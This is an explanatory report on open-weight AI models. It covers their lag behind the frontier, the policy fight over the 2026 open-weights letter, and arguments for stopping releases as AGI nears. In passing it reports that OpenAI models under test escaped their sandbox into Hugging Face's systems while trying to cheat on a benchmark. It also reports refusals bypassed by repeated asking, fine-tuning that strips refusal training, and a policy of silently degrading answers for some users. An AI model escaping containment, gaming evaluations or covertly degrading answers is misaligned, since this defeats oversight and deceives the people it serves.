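# Open-weight AI: its value for research now and its costs as AGI approaches

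## What open-weight AI is and how far it trails the frontier

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download, run and change it. This report is mostly about large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. A developer trains such a model by running it on vast amounts of data and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The program that runs the finished model is short. The model's abilities depend almost entirely on the weights, and most of the money goes into producing them.

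Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running it is harder than storing it, because the weights have to sit in the memory of specialised chips. People with less hardware use smaller, less capable models. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of a general index, and the best that runs on one graphics chip scored 23 points below.

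### What a holder of the weights can do

A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Users send it text through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and the developer runs the model and returns the output. The developer can monitor these exchanges, block some of them, ban users, and change or retire the model at any time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that users of an open-weight model can host it privately, send no data back to its maker, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can alter. They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the original computing power and can add a skill, change a style or weaken the model's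 tendency to refuse harmful requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they decide what data to accept. Users who have the weights can also read the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer and alter them to see what changes, whereas an ordinary API returns only the answer.

The same freedom removes most of the developer's safeguards. Monitoring, filters that screen requests and bans on abusive users all work only while the developer controls access. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's own tests, the testers got past the refusal without reversing the training, by asking again a few times.

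A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, as several do, but it cannot recall them once they are public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, after discovering that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. After release, a developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot remove or patch the copies on other people's machines if someone discovers a danger later.

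### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", but most don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of the term. The non-profit has maintained the definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, and it published a separate one for AI in October 2024. Under the AI definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot legally share, an exception that some critics thought too lenient.

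Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the required account of the data. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an enthusiastic piece in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, concedes that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. Many licences fall short too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classifies published weights as unrestricted, restricted-use or non-commercial, and puts Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 in the restricted-use group.

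A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation. Such models exist, but none are near the frontier. Mozilla cites a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released in full. Full release matters for research because a scientist with only the weights can examine what a model does but will struggle to trace a behaviour back to the data that produced it.

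### Where the frontier stands

The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which lies beyond the frontier, is AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Some companies use looser definitions. Under this one, a model can far exceed people in one field without being AGI.

No public model meets it as of December 2026. The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all are closed. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A few weeks earlier, Epoch had tried to automate its own work by giving six leading models 11 of the group's tasks, with about the context a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026)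 reported in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met the group's standards. The closed models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that required broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Results like these go out of date quickly, and Fable 5.2 came out after the test.

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot is currently ahead, having followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, has about 750 billion parameters (Interconnects, *GLM-5.3*), at most a third as many as Kimi K3. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, followed in October by V4.1 Flash (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). Other developers build on Alibaba's Qwen models more than on any others. An autumn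 study by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*).

Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Ergo now has the highest general scores among American open-weight models. Others include Meta's Muse Spark Open, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's older gpt-oss models.

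### How researchers measure the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most general estimates from 2026 fall between two and six months, but the figure depends a good deal on the method of measurement.

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on an index and count the days since a public closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Raschka's figures show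 no steady trend in the lag at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 in early 2025 and Kimi K3 by 95 in July 2026.

Epoch AI tries to account for noise in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and asked how recently the closed frontier had not been significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead of a past closed leader in at least 5% of these resamples, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. In symbols, the lag on day *t* is

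*t* − max{ *s* : P(open model at *t* beats closed leader at *s*) ≥ 0.05 }

The average lag over the period was four months. The 5% rule favors the open models, and the average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released more than eight months apart.

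Other general estimates are similar. The Hugging Face study puts the gap at two to five months, as 凤凰网 reports. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on task length, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, the gap would close within a year. That projection may be unreliable because the data set is so small, and Epoch's average gap moved the other way, from three months for the period 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

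In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. On the range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the ranges less, because it has few of them, and they lacked the active defenders of a well-guarded network. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so their true level is probably slightly higher.

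AISI warned that its result could not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By October, the open model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched them on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart give it 160, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, which makes the lag six to seven months. The top closed score had risen to 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

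### Why a single figure can mislead

The measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmark. Developers can tune a model to a public test without cheating, by training it on similar problems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. In Amazon's figures for Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9%) and Ergo (74.2%) both beat Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2%) on DeepSWE, a public coding test. On software tasks that Amazon had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.8%, while Ergo scored 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%. Amazon wrote the second test and has a product to sell, but its own model scored well below Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on it.

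The lag also differs from skill to skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in hacking. Kimi K3, by contrast, was weaker in hacking than overall. It ranked third in the world on a general index when its weights came out, but in tests published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, it achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 attempts, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of furniture assembly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one fixed set of tests cannot track the gap over several years, because every benchmark belongs to the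 period that produced it.

One proposed explanation for the uneven profile is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a model distilled from Claude's answers would pick up general skills but not advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block most answers about hacking. This explanation fits Kimi K3 but fits GLM-5.2 poorly, since GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than at most other things. Interconnects argues that distillation does not explain GLM-5.3's progress either. How much distillation contributes matters for any forecast, because if open developers depend heavily on the outputs of closed models, a closed laboratory could lengthen the lag by keeping its best model to itself.

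Laboratories already keep some models to themselves, and every figure above measures the lag from the day a closed model became public. Raschka and Epoch AI both caution that a company may have had the capability earlier. Open-weight models therefore trail the laboratories' internal models by longer than they trail the models on sale, though outsiders cannot measure the difference well.

Even so, within months of a leading company releasing its best model, people outside these companies can download one that is nearly as capable, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. This helps researchers and outside auditors, but it also helps anyone with harmful aims. Supporters and critics of open weights disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks today, and whether they still will as models approach AGI.

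## The case for keeping AI open up to the frontier

Some supporters of open weights want developers to keep publishing them however capable the models become. Most accept that people can misuse a published model more easily than a closed one, but they worry more about a few companies holding the strongest systems and everyone else renting access on those companies' terms. This worries them more as models become more capable, so they do not see AGI as an obvious point at which to stop publishing. Few are absolutists, though, and their arguments support openness at the frontier to different degrees.

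### The July 2026 letter

Industry gave this position its most prominent backing after a Chinese release alarmed American officials. On 17 July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights within ten days. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions after three days because demand was so high. American officials were soon discussing how to discourage companies from using Chinese models. They considered procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A year earlier the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have blocked American access to their technology without a government licence.

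Twenty-five companies and organisations led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention China. Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also signed. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, as James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

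OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not initially sign the letter. Two days before it, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, the absences drew more attention than the letter. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed when Microsoft stopped adding names. Apple and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) were not among them. Ai2, a non-profit laboratory that builds fully open models, published its own statement on the same day as the letter.

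No ban followed. In August the White House drew up a framework for testing new models before release, but it left out American open-weight models, at least at first, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November officials were considering the milder step of requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The requirement would cover companies including DoorDash, which had signed the letter, and Airbnb, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

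### What the signatories argue

The letter's first argument is that open weights lower costs. A startup or university can build on an advanced model without training its own, and can use expensive frontier models only for problems that need them. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant that moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the open DeepSeek V4 Flash. The signatories say open weights also increase competition, because many firms can adapt and sell the same model, and chipmakers and cloud companies compete to run it. Customers also keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one supplier.

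These are good reasons to have open models, but they don't require open models at the frontier. Lindy switched because a cheaper model was good enough for the job.

The signatories also argue that, because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. In an example from that month, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and got into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. One of them was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026).

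This was a real drawback of relying on closed models, because safeguards against attackers hindered the victim. But GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse, and a closed developer could in principle supply one to defenders it has verified. The programmer antirez doubts that such schemes reach enough people. If no laboratory has let the volunteers who maintain open-source software into its security program, they can't find all the bugs they otherwise might. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that he agreed with much of the letter but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

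The signatories also deny that closed models are safe by default. Thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. If most of the economy runs on a handful of such models, a breach or hidden fault in one affects everyone who depends on it. The July incident fits this argument too, since the models that broke in belonged to a closed laboratory.

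The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose prohibition. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They defend distillation as a normal technique and favor targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models. They also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which leaves room for later restrictions, but they don't say what would make those timely.

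### Who stands to gain

Most of the positions match the commercial interests of those who hold them. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so a popular open model adds to its sales whoever built it. Startups and their investors want cheap models. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) points out that one of the original 25 signatories, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz and another signatory, Y Combinator, set up. Moonshot had its own reason to publish Kimi K3's weights, because it was short of computing capacity. Krywko notes that open weights would let other companies host the model on their machines and spread it far beyond Moonshot's.

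OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models nobody else has. Both were preparing to list on the stock market in July, and cheap open rivals threatened their margins. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies.

Some positions fit this pattern less well. OpenAI and Google signed a letter in favour of their competitors, although both also publish open models and signing committed them to nothing. Amodei opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese models, even though a ban would shield Anthropic from competition.

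### Who ends up holding the models

The fullest versions of the argument come from individuals, several of whom have worked in companies that build on open technology. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) replies to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning.

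He first argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee that a computer will never be used to send a blackmail email. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow access only to a narrow, filtered service. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, edit its weights and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead over everyone else grows.

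Howard argued that if AI becomes extremely powerful, everybody who wants money or power will try to get a full model. Governments and large companies can train one. Others will steal one through bribery, blackmail or hacking, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control access. Restricting access would then leave the technology with the rich and the unscrupulous. Howard feared that such groups could become "more powerful than any state", and noted that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. He preferred to regulate harmful uses, protect sensitive infrastructure, and let experts everywhere study threats with the best models available.

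Howard's argument is strongest when applied to AGI. He fears licensing in a world where AI keeps improving, and says that if progress stalls, licensing would be unnecessary but bearable.

Some of Howard's premises look weaker now. He estimated that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, which any large company could afford. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* now puts the cost in the billions, so fewer outsiders can train their own than Howard expected. Howard also held that developing a model cannot in itself cause harm, but the Hugging Face breach happened during a developer's own tests. Finally, he argued against haste partly because a forecast gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, which looks far too confident given the progress since.

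His point about theft has held up better. antirez thinks AI could drive humans extinct, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of its risks. Even the most dangerous closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and one person with access could leak it. Open models, by contrast, come out after testing, when similar models have already been on sale for some time. This argument defends present practice well, but it depends on open models trailing the frontier and would no longer hold if developers published their best models immediately.

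In his 2026 essay, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he rejects openness at all costs. But he complains that scientists increasingly need a company's permission to work with the best systems. He cites an Anthropic policy that let the company silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

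On safety, he argues that medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that AI needs the same. He proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing and access to state-of-the-art models, where academics could work without joining a private laboratory. Such a commons could admit thousands of researchers without releasing weights publicly, so his essay supports wider access more directly than it supports open release.

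### The burden of proof

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open model weaker than its own GPT-5, while Meta delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns. Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who had led public policy at the image-generation company Stability AI, saw an unspoken consensus forming that open models should stay behind the frontier. He argued against that consensus in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

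Brooks grants that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, but society can also stop harm outside the model. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. He also considers how much confidence to place in estimates of a risk's probability and severity. For the gravest risks, that confidence was low in 2025. Brooks would restrict a general-purpose technology only when the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures can't reduce it. The harm from restriction seems much clearer to him. He calls it "digital feudalism", an economy in which people must automate their work with tools rented from a few companies.

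He does accept controls on technology with no plausible lawful use and, if necessary, a requirement that frontier developers get outside evaluations before release.

Brooks offers a rule for deciding whose result can change as evidence comes in. He wrote that the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Z.ai's decision a year later to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 makes that premise much weaker, at least for cyberattacks. His rule could also lead a government to act too late, because confident evidence may arrive only after a dangerous model is already on thousands of machines. Evaluating models before release could solve this, but only if a bad result can stop the release.

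Ai2 argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that trust should rest on evidence that independent researchers can examine, not on a developer's assurances. It includes in that evidence the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the data and checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. The final weights alone would not have been enough for that study. Most open-weight models, including Kimi K3, supply only part of the evidence that trust requires by Ai2's standard.

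### A law that would require openness

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, would go further and make openness compulsory. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The same day, Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposed a different law that would require any company offering a model to the public to release its weights. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of Claude Fable on the day it went on sale, but internal and research models would be exempt.

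Gold believes a duty to publish would slow the race, whereas the rules Amodei favours would protect the leaders. He argues that the leading laboratories help write such rules because few others understand the technology, and that the rules then grow more complicated until only large companies can afford to comply. A duty to publish would require a real sacrifice from the leaders and, he says, leave them nothing to "game or dodge". He doesn't explain how it would slow the race. Presumably a company would earn much less from a model that rivals could host as soon as it was released, and would have less money to train the next one.

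The exemption for internal models looks like a large loophole. A laboratory could keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker models, or only products made with the best one. Development might then continue at about the same speed while outsiders saw less of it than they do now. Competitors in countries without the law would also get each published advance.

### How far the software analogy holds

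The signatories and Howard, who calls models "just software", both rely on the history of open-source software. The letter begins with the programmers of the 1980s who challenged the belief that companies had to tightly control their code. Open-source code now supports most of the internet, and the signatories conclude that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

The analogy with open-source software partly holds. When thousands of strangers can examine a program, they find flaws that its developers missed, and they have no reason to protect the developers' reputation. Published weights similarly let many outsiders probe a model, repeat one another's tests and report failures without fear that the company will close their accounts.

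However, nobody can read a model's weights line by line, as programmers read source code. Huxiu argues that the letter therefore swaps one claim for another. Open software is safer because people can see how it works, but open weights can be safer only because people can test them. Testing gives weaker assurance. A reviewer can sometimes establish from a short program's code that it never sends data to a stranger, but someone who has tried a million prompts on a model still doesn't know what it will do with the next one. Studying a model's internal numbers gives researchers only partial clues. So outsiders can check an open model better than a closed one, but not nearly as well as open-source code.

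A bigger difference between open-source software and open-weight AI is whether users will adopt repairs. When someone finds a security hole in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a corrected version, and users have good reason to install it because the hole puts them at risk. An AI developer can also publish a corrected model, and this works much as it does for software if the fault hurts the user, such as a habit of writing insecure code. But if the fault is that the model helps people plan attacks, it harms people other than the user. An attacker will keep the old version or strip the safeguards from the new one.

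## The case for openness only until models become dangerous

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them for good, and this matters more as models become more capable. Many people who welcome open weights today therefore want developers to stop publishing them at some point before AGI. They think it was right to open early models, but that doing the same with stronger ones could be disastrous.

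The idea is older than today's open-weight language models. Its two best-known early statements date from 2016, when OpenAI was new and seemed likely to share most of what it made.

### Sutskever's email

OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, and its founders praised open-source AI in interviews. Within days, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, questioned the plan with an analogy to the atomic bomb. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent the essay to OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk and warned that openness might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to three colleagues. One of them, OpenAI's research lead Ilya Sutskever, replied within the hour.

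Sutskever took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

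OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, after Musk had sued the company for abandoning its mission. The main text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation at "science". According to the rest of the sentence, which appears in a copy of the thread that sdan (2024) posted on GitHub, sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". So the email gives a safety reason for closing later, but the only reason it gives for starting open is to attract staff.

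Sutskever was writing about code and science. In 2016, someone with OpenAI's code would still have needed the hardware to train a system. Having a model's weights lets someone skip the training, so the worry about unscrupulous people applies more strongly to weights. But weights alone don't reveal how to build a better model.

Other readers disagreed with Alexander's essay. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) defended a petition for open-source AI and hoped to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale projects. Hibbard thought it would matter a great deal how much computing power the first human-level AI needed. If only large organisations can afford that much, a careless individual with the code is less of a threat than a secret project with both the code and the hardware.

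### Bostrom's framework

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the first academic treatment of the subject, and the journal *Global Policy* published a later version in 2017. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He also considered openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but he did not list trained weights.

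For the near term, Bostrom asks whether openness speeds up AI and whether faster AI is good. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so free release lets more people use what already exists. A single developer that chooses to be more open probably also speeds up research a little. A rule forcing everyone to be open has less predictable effects, because companies might invest less in ideas they can't profit from. The same uncertainty applies to Jake Gold's proposed law. Even considering cyberattacks, surveillance and autonomous weapons, Bostrom judged that faster progress would do more good than harm in the short and medium term.

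For the long term he sets two problems. The control problem is how to design extremely advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions such AI empowers use it for the common good. A form of openness is good in the long run if it helps with these problems, and his answer differs with what a developer shares:

| What the developer shares | Near term | Long term |
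| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and source code | Good | Mixed, and probably harmful close to advanced AI |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Good | Good |

Sharing code and science comes out worst because it shrinks the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less free to pause for safety work. It also makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI. Bostrom counts this in favour of sharing, but thinks the other political effects probably outweigh it.

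Outsiders improve safety methods partly by correcting a bias in developers' judgment. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether their system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. This reason for involving outsiders doesn't weaken as AI advances. Bostrom would therefore let external researchers contribute to safety work, as long as the developer doesn't have to disclose too much sensitive information.

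Bostrom considers a policy of opening first and closing later. If advanced AI is far off, anything a developer publishes now will have spread widely by the final stage of development anyway. Early openness then has little downside, and a project could "start out open and then switch to a closed development policy" when the time comes. But Bostrom points out that openness is attractive partly because it might commit developers to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and a developer that keeps the option of closing has made no such commitment. He adds in a note that switching from closed to open may be easier than the reverse, in which case starting open also reduces a developer's flexibility.

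How to weigh the benefits of openness against its risks depends on ethics as well as forecasts. Nearly 1% of the human population dies each year, so people who care mostly about those now alive have a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI soon. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would end humanity's prospects, and Bostrom's doubts about openness late in AI development matter most to them.

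*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) turned the framework into advice for companies. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be "extremely unsafe". Anyone with enough computing power could run it, and nobody could easily shut it down or stop it from copying itself. But she also thought complete secrecy was a mistake, and suggested that a developer could, for instance, publish the code that defines a system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. That suggestion is now outdated because a modern language model's goals are spread through its weights along with its skills, and nobody knows how to publish one without the other.

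### The argument in steps

No single author sets out the whole argument for open weights, but most versions of it rest on five premises:

1. Published weights bring research benefits now that closed models don't.
2. As models near AGI, those benefits shrink, or researchers can get them without publication.
3. The harm people can do with a published model grows with its capability.
4. Nobody can withdraw a published model.
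5. The good of spreading power does not outweigh the harm of publishing very capable models.

Therefore, developers should publish weights now and stop before models become too dangerous.

A little notation helps to show how the premises fit together. For a model of capability *c*, let *R*(*c*) be the research value, and other everyday value, that only publication provides. Let *P*(*c*) be the value of spreading power, and *H*(*c*) the harm that publication adds to what people could already do, over all the years the model stays in circulation. Developers should publish when

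*R*(*c*) + *P*(*c*) > *H*(*c*)

and the argument says that this holds for today's models but fails at some level of capability before AGI.

The case for eventually stopping open releases can hold even if research benefits do not shrink. If outside research stays as valuable as ever, or becomes more valuable, developers should still stop releasing weights once the harm exceeds that value. Shrinking benefits would only make that point come sooner. This helps the argument's defenders, because Bostrom's point about self-deception suggests that outsiders' safety work could be most valuable at the end.

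The argument needs harms to grow faster than benefits, which is more than the premise about growing harm states. If benefits grew as quickly, developers would never have a reason to stop publishing their models. The argument also needs the premise about power. Jeremy Howard, for example, could accept every other premise and still want developers to publish AGI, because he thinks the danger of a few people controlling AI grows with its capability. Much of his disagreement with the people in this section is about how *P* compares with *H* for very capable models.

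Developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, so they have to decide when to stop from a forecast of serious harm instead of waiting to see it. A developer that waits too long to publish loses some months of benefit but can still release the weights later, while one that publishes too early has no remedy. This favours stopping somewhat before developers expect models to become dangerous.

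The advice to publish now rests on research benefits and on a claim the list leaves out, that today's models add too little harm to outweigh those benefits. The list also leaves out the assumptions that someone can tell when the stopping point is near and that a developer can keep a capability from others by withholding its weights. The main objections are to these assumptions.

### Stopping when AGI is near

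Sutskever and Bostrom both tie the move away from openness to the approach of advanced AI. Meta is the largest company to have said something similar after years of publishing its best models. Its record since then shows that such statements constrain a developer only loosely.

In early 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would build AGI and open-source it. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, recalls that Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" that year. Tech Edition quotes him as arguing that AI was so competitive that publishing any one model gave away no great advantage. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could check bad actors because they had more computing power to run the models.

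Meta's tone changed on 30 July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public note, that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta would share the benefits as broadly as possible but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no capability or date at which Meta would stop open-sourcing its models.

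Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in spring 2026. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that Meta offered it privately to selected partners and said it might open later versions.

Meta changed direction again on 10 August, when Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that argued for distributing superintelligence widely. That day Meta also released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also gave an independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

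Meta introduced its most capable models yet in *Muse Wonder* (12 October 2026) and offered them through its API. Three days later, it released the promised weights as Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons.

Meta's policy went back and forth while AI kept advancing, so nearness to AGI can't explain this sequence. Competition probably explains more. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Zuckerberg presented the August releases as an answer to foreign laboratories. Meta now publishes a model a step below its best and sells access to the best one. This is cautious in one respect, because people have already used a similar model for a while before the weights come out. But Meta's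 best model keeps improving, so staying one step behind would eventually lead the company to publish AGI.

### Stopping when tests show danger

Another version of the view is based on what each model can do, regardless of AGI. Dario Amodei took this position in July 2026, in the statement on Anthropic's website responding to the open-weights letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

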